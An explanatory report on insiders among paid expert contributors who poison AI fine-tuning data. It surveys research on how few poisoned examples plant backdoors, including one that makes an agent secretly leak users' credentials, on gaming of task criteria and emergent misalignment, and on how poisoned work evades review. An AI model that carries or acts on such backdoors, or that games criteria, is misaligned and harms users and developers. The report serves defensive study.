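# Insider poisoning of AI training data supplied by credentialed experts

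## How experts supply training data and where an insider could interfere

Data poisoning means deliberately placing examples in an AI model's training data to change how the model behaves. An insider is someone with legitimate access to the process that produces the data, or someone using an account that has it. AI developers now pay doctors, lawyers, scientists and engineers to write and grade examples for fine-tuning, which is the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Companies admit these credentialed experts because of a degree, licence, publication record or professional post, and the access they receive makes them insiders.

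Poisoning can shift a model's behaviour generally, for instance by biasing its medical advice towards one treatment. It can also install a backdoor, meaning unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. A model with a backdoor behaves normally on every test that lacks the trigger, so good test results are weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

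The trade in expert data is young. When Scale AI was founded in 2016, it supplied data from contractors who labelled images and text. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 Scale AI was recruiting people with doctorates and nursing degrees, while OpenAI was turning to newer suppliers such as Mercor. In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), put its network at more than five million experts. Far fewer work at any one time, with an earlier company figure of about 30,000 a week.

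Mercor's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June, according to Riley's *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (2026). Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, and it pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Those last three figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained and that 智东西's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (2026) relayed in Chinese. Figures for the whole market are much less reliable. Online Journalism Awards' *The Invisible Labor of AI*, an award entry for The Verge, gives $10 billion a year but attributes the sum to Mercor alone, whose revenue is too low for that to be correct. At best, the sum is a rough guess at what AI developers spend on all such suppliers.

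### From recruitment to fine-tuning

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for his sore knee. A good answer warns him that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist about a safer painkiller, and lists the signs of bleeding that need urgent care. A developer that wants its model to answer this way buys examples from a supplier, which finds doctors to provide them.

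For a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people in various professions who do this kind of work. 凤凰网 published the feature in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). One interviewee, a content marketer under the pseudonym Katya, answered specific questions about her CV on camera from an automated interviewer called Melvin. Weeks later she received an offer that required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer.

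Proof of identity is a separate step. Mercor's *ID Verification* page asks for a government document and a short selfie video, which an outside firm, Persona, uses to confirm who the person is. In most cases the expert repeats this for every new offer. Some projects add a test of skill. Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Productivity Index*, describe how Mercor picked experts, primary care doctors among them, to write a benchmark: an interview of 30 to 45 minutes, then a paid assessment of one to two hours in writing prompts and scoring criteria. (A benchmark tests models and does not train them, but the people and the skills overlap.)

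The doctor is now a contributor, someone who writes or grades training examples, and is told little about the purpose of the instructions. Projects run under code names, and managers call the buyer "the client". According to Dzieza's feature in 凤凰网, contracts forbid workers who learn the client's name from sharing it, even with colleagues. This secrecy hampers a would-be poisoner, who may not know which model the work will reach, but it also makes it hard for honest contributors to ask each other about a project that looks odd.

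For the warfarin question, the doctor might write an ideal answer, choose the better of two answers, or list what any good answer must contain. A second person, the quality reviewer, then accepts, corrects or rejects the work. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for 7,034 medical examples and 111 physicians. Each example began with a real user's question and two candidate answers. Three physicians independently chose the better answer, and the majority decided. A language model, GPT-5.1, drafted scoring criteria to fit that choice. One physician proposed revisions, an independent physician audited them, and a set of criteria passed only when both agreed. Three-quarters of the sets passed in the first round, and the rest needed a second or third.

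The physicians worked 632.2 hours at $24 an hour. That is under five and a half minutes per example, and if the total covers all the work, that time included three preference votes and at least two people reading a list of criteria. Review by two physicians is a real barrier to a lone insider. But at about a minute per judgement, a reviewer is probably checking that nothing looks wrong, which is a much weaker test than working out the answer from scratch.

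After approval, the supplier delivers the examples and the developer trains on them. An insider could interfere through an admitted account, while writing or reviewing examples, or while handling files after approval. Staff and engineers have the most opportunity to tamper after approval. Even a well-run process can change the data at that stage. In *ClinAlign*, GPT-5.1 rewrote each list into a standard format after both physicians had agreed on it.

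### What each product does to a model

A written answer (workers call it a "golden output") is text for the model to imitate. Training adjusts the model to make the doctor's words more probable after the patient's question. If x is the question and y₁, y₂, … are the successive pieces of the answer, training lowers this quantity:

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The model is trained to imitate whatever the contributor wrote, including anything planted. What it learns this way does not always carry over to new questions. When Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 9,000 answers to 3,000 health questions, its score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 unseen questions showed no lasting gain. This result offers defenders little reassurance, because the answers were written by GPT-5.1, the model was small, and a backdoor has to teach only one narrow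 association, which is probably far easier to learn than good medicine.

A preference grading is a choice between two answers. Developers commonly use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. The usual assumption is that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

and further training then pushes the main model towards answers with high scores. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, object that a single score is hard to interpret. It is hard to audit for the same reason, since a crooked vote leaves no text to inspect. Voting does limit what one person can do. Where three physicians vote, a lone insider settles only the cases on which the other two disagree. The agreement figures in *ClinAlign* imply that two physicians picked at random disagreed on about 30% of examples,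 so the limit is looser than it sounds.

Scoring criteria, or rubrics, break a good answer into checkable statements. For the warfarin question one might read "warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding". *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used 7 to 20 such items per question and labelled each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. An automatic judge, itself a language model, decides which items an answer meets, and the weighted share becomes the reward. The model being trained writes several answers to the same question, eight in *ClinAlign*, and the training method compares each reward R with the group:

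advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers above the mean more probable and answers below it less probable, so small grading mistakes can matter a good deal. For example, if the eight answers average 0.55 and one of them scores 0.60 on ten equally weighted criteria, training encourages that answer. If the judge awarded one of its points wrongly, the correct score is 0.50 against a corrected average of about 0.54, and training should have discouraged it. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports reversals of this kind and found that judges gave credit for information the answer did not contain. The judge in *ClinAlign* matched a reference judge on 87.6% of decisions.

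Rubrics can affect more of a model's training than the other two products. Each rubric scores every answer the model attempts to its question, and its criteria can be reused for other questions. Lyu and colleagues condensed their physicians' criteria into 119 general principles and used those to generate rubrics for 16,872 further questions. A bad criterion that survived into a principle would shape training on questions its author never saw. Experiments are needed to determine how many poisoned examples an attack requires, but a count of examples doesn't capture this kind of reuse.

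In the same experiment, training on GPT-5.1's unedited drafts raised a small model's score on a hard medical benchmark from 5.2% to 21.2%, and training on the physicians' revised versions raised it to 22.9%. Much of an "expert" dataset may therefore be machine text that experts corrected and approved. If a supplier keeps the drafts, a reviewer can separate out the experts' changes, which are a small part of the text, and check them for tampering.

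### Honest error, low effort, fraud and poisoning

Most causes of bad examples have nothing to do with sabotage. Honest error is the most common excuse, and often the true explanation, because competent doctors disagree. The three physicians in *ClinAlign* were unanimous on only 55.2% of examples, so the average vote had about a 15% chance of being the odd one out. A contributor who voted dishonestly on one example in a hundred would not stand out from this ordinary disagreement.

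Errors usually scatter across topics, though doctors who learned the same outdated guideline will repeat the same mistake. Management can also push a whole team in one direction. 健闻咨询's *训练大模型的医生干不动了* (2026) collects accounts from three doctors who left jobs training medical AI in China. One graded a health chatbot for a large internet company, where two people scored each conversation, reconciled their scores and passed the result to a team leader. The leader sent work back if it contained too many full marks, so the graders looked for faults in good answers. Anyone studying those scores later would find a coordinated and deliberate distortion, even though the graders did not intend to harm the model.

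Low-effort work looks rushed, with formulaic answers, criteria that almost any answer would meet, and machine drafts approved with hardly a change. Deadlines encourage it. Another of the three doctors, who tagged patient records, had a daily target of 150 patients, which rose until even 300 no longer earned full performance pay. In Dzieza's feature in 凤凰网, a television writer working for Mercor tried to look faster by switching off the monitoring software while he read instructions and working unpaid when he ran over time. The log then records careful work as quick work, which makes it an unreliable signal for defenders.

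People who commit fraud for pay lie about who did the work or how it was done. The person behind the account may lack the qualification, or may paste in a chatbot's text when the rules require their own writing. The resulting data tends to be fluent, uniform and plausible, because the fraudster wants it to be accepted and does not care what the model learns from it.

A poisoner also wants the work to pass review, and so has good reason to write carefully. In a backdoor attack, each example may be defensible on its own, but many examples together link some feature of the question to some behaviour in the answer. A poisoner can also introduce a more general bias by recommending an acceptable treatment in every answer but choosing one treatment too often across the whole set. A reviewer who reads one example at a time may see nothing to reject.

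Ordinary faults in the data make a poisoner harder to detect, because poisoned examples are mixed in with other bad ones and any that are questioned have an innocent explanation. A supplier that deals with sloppy and machine-written work every day will also design its filters to catch that kind of work, and a careful poisoner's examples will pass them. Fraud for pay can give a poisoner direct access, since an account held by the wrong person can be used to poison data as easily as to cheat. And when a supplier responds to bad work by dropping the contributor, it may never check the contributor's earlier, accepted work for poisoning.

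High turnover also makes statistical detection harder. A screenwriter whose essay Longreads (2026) featured was hired for and dismissed from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Testing whether one person handled more bad items than chance would explain requires a large sample of that person's work, and few projects that short will provide one.

### What a credential leaves open

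A medical licence is better evidence that its holder can answer the warfarin question than that the holder is the one typing. SHRM's *The First Line of Defense* (2026), a notice from the American association of human-resources managers, warns of stand-ins who take interviews for other people and of fake credentials, and calls traditional background checks insufficient for remote hiring. The notice advertises a webinar, which gives SHRM a reason to sound alarmed. But Mercor evidently takes the problem seriously, since it has advertised for a fraud engineer to work on identity verification and "project-level fraud". Checks that add too much friction can put off legitimate applicants, an adviser cautioned in a Fortune (2025) report on North Korean IT workers and fraudulent hires.

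It is harder for suppliers to establish that experts are independent of one another than to verify their identities, and the way suppliers recruit adds to the difficulty. Mercor pays for referrals, and one screenwriter in Dzieza's feature heard of the company through a link that a colleague had posted in a Facebook group for members of the writers' union. Most professions fill vacancies this way, but it means that a contributor and the quality reviewer who approves the work may know each other, even though the supplier's records show two separately verified professionals. Review by a second expert does not protect against poisoning if that expert approves the work as a favour to a friend.

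No document records whether a contributor intends to do harm. Mercor's screening includes criminal history, which would catch only people who have a record, and not all of them. Many contributors have a grievance. An Emmy-winning documentary director described the work to a colleague as being handed a shovel to dig one's own grave. Such resentment is common in many jobs and seldom leads to sabotage, so it is weak evidence about any individual, but it does make it unwise to assume that well-qualified contributors are loyal.

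### Evidence from comparable systems

There is little direct evidence of poisoning by paid experts, partly because suppliers and developers work under confidentiality and have little reason to publish their failures. Journals, AI conferences and judged sports have trusted credentialed strangers for longer, and all have had experts commit fraud. The data-supply industry has also had fraud in its everyday dealings with contractors. Some of these cases left detailed public records, which can show how people gained entry, how many acted together, how long they went undetected and what exposed them. The comparison is fair on these points because a journal, like a data supplier, admits people on their credentials, divides the work among experts who may never meet, and relies on one expert to approve what another produces.

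The comparison is weakest on motive. People who rig reviews or invent qualifications want careers or money, whereas a poisoner wants control of a model. Someone who earns by the paper or by the task keeps going, and repetition often exposes the fraud, but a poisoner can stop as soon as enough examples are in. Detection rates from the older cases therefore probably overstate how often poisoning would be caught. The frequency of fraud in journals also can't be used to estimate the frequency of poisoning, because money and promotion tempt many people and corrupting a model presumably tempts few. The record also contains only the schemes that somebody caught.

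## How few poisoned examples change a fine-tuned model

The risk from insiders depends heavily on how many poisoned examples an attack needs. Experiments published since October 2025 suggest that for backdoors, the absolute number of poisoned examples (the poison count) predicts success much better than their share of the training data does. For some other kinds of poisoning, the share still matters a good deal. Researchers used to state the requirement mostly as a percentage, which made large datasets look safe, since an attacker who needed 1% would have to poison 5,000 examples in a set of 500,000.

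### Pretraining with 250 poisoned documents

The central evidence is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained 72 language models. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, before any fine-tuning, and uses mostly text from the web. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The team trained models of every size on about 20 tokens, or pieces of words, per parameter, and also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they did three training runs with 100 poisoned documents, three with 250 and three with 500.

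The team tried to plant a crude behaviour, making the model produce gibberish after the trigger. They measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is high when a text is improbable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly garbled text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter models and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter ones. Training the largest models on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest did not protect them.

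Another experiment tested the same idea with a different behaviour and used less compute. The team resumed the pretraining of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, with poisoned shares between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. However, the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same training batch, perhaps because it needs several successive training steps to learn a behaviour.

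### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

Contributors to expert-curated data play no part in pretraining, so the fine-tuning experiments match their situation more closely. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. They scattered the poisoned examples at random through datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples and repeated each experiment five times. Increasing the clean data a hundredfold made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

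They also searched for a formula that fits the results. For Llama, with n examples in total and β of them poisoned, the fit was

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

The exponent shrinks quickly as β rises. It is about 0.22 for 10 poisoned examples and 0.01 for 30, and once it is close to zero the size of the dataset hardly affects the result. The formula gives these approximate success rates:

| Poisoned examples | 1,000 examples in total | 10,000 in total | 100,000 in total |
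|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

Clean data dilutes a backdoor when there are very few poisoned examples, but most of that protection is gone by 30. These values come from a fitted curve, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well. The curve also levels off at 86%, which is too low for some runs. One Llama model trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 answered 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused every harmful request without it.

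GPT-3.5-turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, showed the same pattern. In the language-switching task, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. The harmful-request task took more poisoned examples than it had with Llama, and the team could not find out why, because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models.

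These counts depend partly on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model. In datasets of 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. A developer who uses a lower rate is somewhat safer, though few would choose a learning rate for that reason.

### Why the count can matter more than the share

Training lowers the total loss over all examples, and a model with a backdoor can achieve low loss on both clean and poisoned ones. Clean examples without the trigger contain almost no information about how to respond when it is present, so adding thousands more does little to remove the backdoor. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset any remaining dilution.

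A general bias is different, because honest examples contradict it directly. If one contributor always recommends the same blood thinner, examples from colleagues who recommend others counteract the bias, so the outcome should depend on the proportion of biased examples.

For a backdoor, then, a fixed number of poisoned examples becomes harder to find as a dataset grows without becoming much less effective. Take 250 as a round figure:

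| Size of dataset | Share that 250 examples form | Chance that a random sample of 100 contains at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 99% |
| 50,000 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 500,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

Even the 99% figure overstates the chance of catching the poisoning, because the reviewer must also recognise the poisoned example. Quality targets can miss poisoning too. A supplier that guarantees 99.5% good examples in a set of 50,000 could deliver 250 poisoned ones and still meet the guarantee.

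### Harder behaviours and newer models

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a narrow set of simple behaviours and did not know whether a more complex one would need more data. They also acknowledge that they had not shown that a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic later training. They note that fine-tuning data often comes from external contractors, whom adversaries could infiltrate, but that how feasible this is in practice has been studied less. Their fine-tuning experiments began with the poisoned data already in place, so they don't measure how hard it is to insert. The models they tested are also old by late 2026.

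Newer experiments have filled some of these gaps. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct follow-up on fine-tuning. It used Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and tested a harder behaviour than gibberish, in which an agent carries out the user's task but also leaks the user's credentials without mentioning it. Across 161 training runs, the behaviour never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the dataset, and success became common from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend as the poisoned share of the dataset rose. This supports the argument that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, though the threshold was about ten times higher than for the language switch. However, the clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the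 one with Llama. Chance also mattered near the threshold, where four runs on the same mixture gave success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

A few examples are still enough to teach a model a simple behaviour. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports an average success rate of 91% with 90 poisoned examples. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, tested a task closer to expert work, sorting security alerts. They added 100 malicious alerts about one user, labelled as harmless, to 1,000 ordinary ones. Two small models trained on this data dismissed every malicious alert about that user. When trained on clean data alone, the Qwen model had already missed 71% of those alerts and the Llama model 20%, so the poison clearly caused most of the misses only in the Llama model. It also lowered that model's accuracy on ordinary alerts from 96% to about 83%, which a careful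 buyer would notice.

The content of the poisoned examples can matter as much as their number. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) held the model, the clean data and the poison count fixed and changed only which poisoned examples they used. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80% across three tasks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They also fine-tuned Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, on 200 clean examples and two poisoned ones. Random pairs succeeded 16% of the time on average, and the best pair they found succeeded 72% of the time. An experiment with randomly chosen examples can therefore overestimate how many a skilled attacker needs.

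Finding that pair took 200 rounds of fine-tuning and testing, though, and a contributor who doesn't know which model will be trained on the work can't test examples on it beforehand. Examples the team selected on one model still beat random ones on about half of nine other models, so some of the advantage carries over. In the same experiments, the amount of clean data sometimes mattered. Doubling it without changing the poisoned examples reduced the success rate to 0% under one training method, but some runs under a more common method still reached 71%.

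### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Fine-tuning usually has several stages, and a backdoor from an early stage has to survive the later ones. Early evidence suggested that later training could weaken or remove it. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples first, further training on about 100,000 clean examples brought the attack's success rate on Llama close to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, a hundred examples that trained directly against the unwanted language switch reduced the attack's success rate to below 30%. A developer can train against a backdoor this way only if the examples cover roughly the right behaviour.

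A newer, less reassuring result is that the effects of poisoning can survive later clean training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining dataset, then trained each model through three clean stages to make it an agent that operates a computer. With the most effective version of the attack, the largest model (4 billion parameters) still ran the planted command on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for a model of 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one of 0.6 billion. These figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt is lower.

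The 0.1% corresponds to roughly half a million documents, far more than a handful of people could write by hand. In a single run with 2,500 documents and a version of the attack that was weaker from the start, the behaviour remained on only 1.4% of prompts. Later clean training evidently doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, but it does seem to weaken one planted with few documents. None of these experiments tested the case that matters most for insiders, in which a few hundred poisoned examples enter an early fine-tuning stage and a full commercial process follows.

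### Examples that are harmless alone

All of this assumes that clean data leaves a backdoor unchanged or weakens it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where the poison works only when clean data is added. The researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers, which contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists from the ordinary model, the fine-tuned copy answered in German 72.0% of the time on prompts that shared a particular feature with the poisoned examples, and never on the control prompts. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

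An expert writing by hand could not copy that experiment, since it depends on text generated by the same base model. Much "expert" data does begin as a machine draft, however, so the case is still somewhat relevant. Another of the team's tests used no generated text for the poison. Its 600 poisoned answers gave genuine but obsolete bird names from a 19th-century book, so a quality reviewer could have defended each one. After the team added 20,000 answers with names still in use, Qwen3-8B's tendency to respond as if it lived in the 19th century rose from 8.1% to 71.9% on prompts with the shared feature. The team acknowledged that the automatic judge was lenient, but the increase is too large for that to explain.

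The effect on misalignment, meaning harmful or hostile behaviour that the developer did not intend, was smaller. Here the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the criteria of a task. When the dataset contained only these examples, 6.7% of answers were misaligned under a prompt similar to the training prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untouched model. When they made up only 20% of a dataset of the same size, the rate was 15.7% under a similar prompt but stayed at 4.5% under an ordinary one.

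Clarke and colleagues suggest that ambiguity is the cause. If every example in a batch has the same feature and involves the same task, either one could predict the odd behaviour, and the model tends to associate it with the task. The behaviour therefore doesn't appear in ordinary conversations, which involve a different task. Clean examples of the task without the feature resolve the ambiguity. In the fine-tuning sets that Souly and colleagues built, every poisoned example already had a clean counterpart, a harmful request that the model refused, so their experiments could not have revealed this effect.

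The finding means that a supplier can't assume one contributor's batch is safe because a small model fine-tuned on it alone shows no bad behaviour. The batch may take effect only when combined with the work of honest colleagues, who unknowingly supply the contrast. It would be safer to train on the full dataset with and without the batch and compare the two models, but this takes far more computation and reveals a backdoor only if the tests happen to include the trigger. The isolated test is still worth running, because most of the poisoned data in other experiments does have an effect alone.

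No one knows how often this would happen in commercial data, by accident or design. The language experiments used two small models, and mixing in unrelated clean data usually produced a weak effect or none. The German experiment also needed a minimum of about 500 poisoned examples, even with 100,000 clean ones.

### Poisoned preference gradings

Many experts only choose between two answers and never write one. *RLHFPoison* (2023) showed that they have some power too, because annotators who deliberately rank answers wrongly can make the reward model favour a property the attacker wants, in this case longer answers. Choosing carefully which rankings to reverse worked much better than reversing them at random.

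In the same month, Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, altered part of a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences to try to make a model obey any harmful request when the trigger was present. According to Clarke and colleagues, poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to produce such a general backdoor. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) used a similar share, with 2,000 poisoned pairs making up 4.6% of one preference dataset.

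Those numbers are much larger than the 50 to 90 written examples that changed GPT-3.5-turbo. One likely reason is that a grading affects the main model only through the reward model, which can't reinforce an unwanted answer until the main model happens to produce it during training. But the preference studies are old, and they report the share of data poisoned at more or less fixed dataset sizes. As Souly and colleagues point out, such work did not vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data. It therefore doesn't show whether 5% is a real threshold or whether a fixed number of poisoned examples would be enough in a larger dataset, so it would be unwise to treat preference data as safe below 5%.

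### Plainly wrong expert advice

An insider may not need a trigger. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure computer code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with bad professional advice (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and personal finance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct answers to the same questions had no such effect. Subtle errors, which reviewers are more likely to miss, did slightly more damage than obvious ones.

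The team then mixed wrong and correct answers in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of health answers or 75% of code answers were wrong. Activity inside the model associated with a "toxic persona" had already risen when 5% of answers were wrong, though behavioural tests found no misalignment at that level. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) tested similar mixtures in coding, finance, health and law. The paper is hard to use because it describes the effect of 10% to 25% wrong data as dramatic in one place and insignificant in another, and because two of its three authors work for a company that sells training data. The curves, as the paper describes them, show moral alignment holding up until more than 75% of the data is wrong.

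The share of poisoned examples seems to matter here, unlike for backdoors. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained newer open models on 5,900 examples of wrong advice, with no correct advice mixed in. After training on bad career advice, about 45% of the model's answers to a set of probing questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 295, had roughly the same effect, but 1% was not enough. When Wang and colleagues mixed 300 wrong answers with 5,700 correct ones, so that 5% were wrong, the model passed the behavioural tests. The two studies used different models and judges, so the comparison is loose, but the result is what one would expect if correct advice directly contradicts wrong advice. Paulo and colleagues also found that the misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60%, depending on which 5% of the examples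 they picked.

A few insiders would struggle to reach the 25% threshold, and Wang and colleagues also found that 120 correct examples were enough to undo almost all the measured misalignment from insecure code. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that dilution can hide misalignment instead of removing it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. On the standard questions, the misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. When they asked for answers in a format that resembled the training code, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code, and they still found some misalignment at 5%. The misalignment could also persist after further training on 10,000 good examples.

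The same thing happened with recipes. In a set of 6,000, a fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but it gave one 8.7% of the time in response to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip. The subject of the bad examples acted as a trigger, although nobody had planted a separate one. If the same holds for medicine, wrong advice confined to one specialty could produce a model that passes every general safety test and misbehaves mainly with patients who ask about that specialty. A developer who buys such data would have to repeat its misalignment tests in each specialty the data covers.

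## Reviewers with stolen identities in journals and AI conferences

To poison a dataset, an insider needs an account that can submit work, and it helps to control another that can approve it. In well-documented cases, people have obtained such accounts under stolen names in peer review, where researchers judge one another's papers before publication. Authors who review their own papers this way are both contributor and quality reviewer, but the records show two independent experts.

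### The 94 false profiles on OpenReview

OpenReview is a nonprofit platform that runs peer review for most of the leading AI conferences. Its staff investigated attempts to manipulate reviews at several of these conferences between February and April 2024, and again in April 2025. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) reports that they found 94 profiles with false identities. Some belonged to meta-reviewers, who weigh the other reviews of a paper and recommend a decision.

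Large AI conferences need so many reviewers that it is easy to become one. Some receive tens of thousands of papers at a single deadline and must match them with a comparable number of reviewers within days. Many organisers therefore recruit through open online forms, where applicants give their position, institution, past publications and email address.

The impostors filled in such forms with the details of real researchers, but gave email addresses that they controlled. The organisers then checked whether each applicant had published enough to review, and the impostors passed because the publications were genuine. Once admitted, they tried to get assigned their own papers, by asking for them or by making the false profile look like a good match, and gave favourable reviews to any they received. Some ran several false profiles to improve their chances. Others traded favourable reviews with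 a partner, as some genuine experts do under their own names.

All 94 profiles had an email address that was confirmed when someone clicked on a link OpenReview had sent to it. In 92 cases the address was at a reputable university, and in the other two it used the domain of an institution that no longer exists. The click shows that the applicant can read mail sent to that address, but not that the address belongs to the researcher named on the form. Many universities let members and visitors create aliases, which are extra addresses that deliver to an existing mailbox, and many of the impostors used an alias that resembled the name of someone else at the university. So a university address shows only that the applicant has some connection to the university, or knows somebody who does.

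Shah and colleagues report that the investigation took a great deal of staff time. They don't say what first made the staff suspicious, perhaps to avoid helping the next impostor. They also don't say how long the profiles had existed. Many conferences automatically import the previous year's list of reviewers, so an impostor who gets through once may receive invitations for years without another check.

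Shah said OpenReview had blocked all 94 impostors before they could do any real damage, according to Retraction Watch's news report on the findings, *University email addresses no longer effective bulwark against fake peer review* (2025). But Shah sits on OpenReview's board, and neither the paper nor the news report gives the number of impostors who had already submitted a review.

### A ring at an engineering journal

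Publishers came to rely on university email addresses partly because earlier fraudsters had used free ones. Many journals ask authors to suggest reviewers and supply their email addresses. ScholarOne, a system that several publishers use to manage submissions, sent the login details for a review to whatever address the journal had on file. Anyone who received them could sign in as the suggested reviewer without further checks, according to Scientific American's *Scams Prompt Attempt to Plug Holes in Scientific Publishing System*, a feature that first appeared in Nature in 2014. The company behind ScholarOne replied that journals were responsible for inviting properly qualified reviewers, but journals had often trusted the authors' suggestions.

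In May 2013, an author told Ali Nayfeh, editor-in-chief of SAGE's *Journal of Vibration and Control*, about emails from two people who claimed to be reviewing his paper. Reviewers don't normally contact authors, and these two wrote from Gmail accounts. SAGE wrote to those accounts and to the institutional addresses of the researchers whose names were on them. One researcher replied that he had not sent the email and did not work in the field.

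About 20 people at SAGE took part in the 14-month inquiry. They traced every paper that the suspect accounts had supposedly written or reviewed. They also compared the wording of reviews, the reviewers authors had nominated, the reference lists, and the time each review took, which was sometimes only a few minutes. This led them to 130 suspicious accounts and to authors who reviewed and cited one another unusually often. In July 2014 SAGE announced the retraction of 60 articles from a four-year period, according to Physics Today's *Peer-review fraud cited in retraction of 60 academic papers* (2014).

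Most of the 60 papers had only reviewers nominated by their authors. The central figure was Peter Chen, an engineer in Taiwan, who resigned from his university in February 2014. Taiwan's state news agency later reported that he had taken sole responsibility. Nayfeh resigned in May.

SAGE retracted a paper if it had evidence that at least one author or reviewer belonged to the ring, a spokesperson told Retraction Watch (*Author in 2014 peer review ring loses 3 papers for peer review problems*, 2016). It refused to reinstate papers even for authors who might have known nothing about the ring. A data supplier that discovered a false reviewer account would likewise have to decide whether to discard everything the account had approved. Discarding it all would be harsh on honest contributors, who should at least keep their pay, but it is probably right. A second review can rescue a sound paper,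 but even repeated readings may not reveal that a training example is part of a backdoor.

After the retractions, the journal still let authors suggest reviewers, but with more safeguards. In December 2014, a newly appointed associate editor noticed another suggested reviewer whose email account looked fake. That discovery began one of three inquiries that led SAGE to retract 17 more papers, according to Retraction Watch's *17 retractions from SAGE journals bring total fake peer review count to 250* (2015).

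### 107 retractions at a cancer journal

Springer retracted papers from *Tumor Biology* in 2015 and 2016, partly for fake reviews, and then began to screen the journal's new papers before production. The screening turned up more names of fake reviewers, and a "deeper manual investigation" followed, according to a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *A new record* (2017). In April 2017, Springer announced that it was retracting 107 papers. Their reviews carried the names of real researchers, with false email addresses. Springer said that some authors may have used an outside editing service, which may have supplied the reviews.

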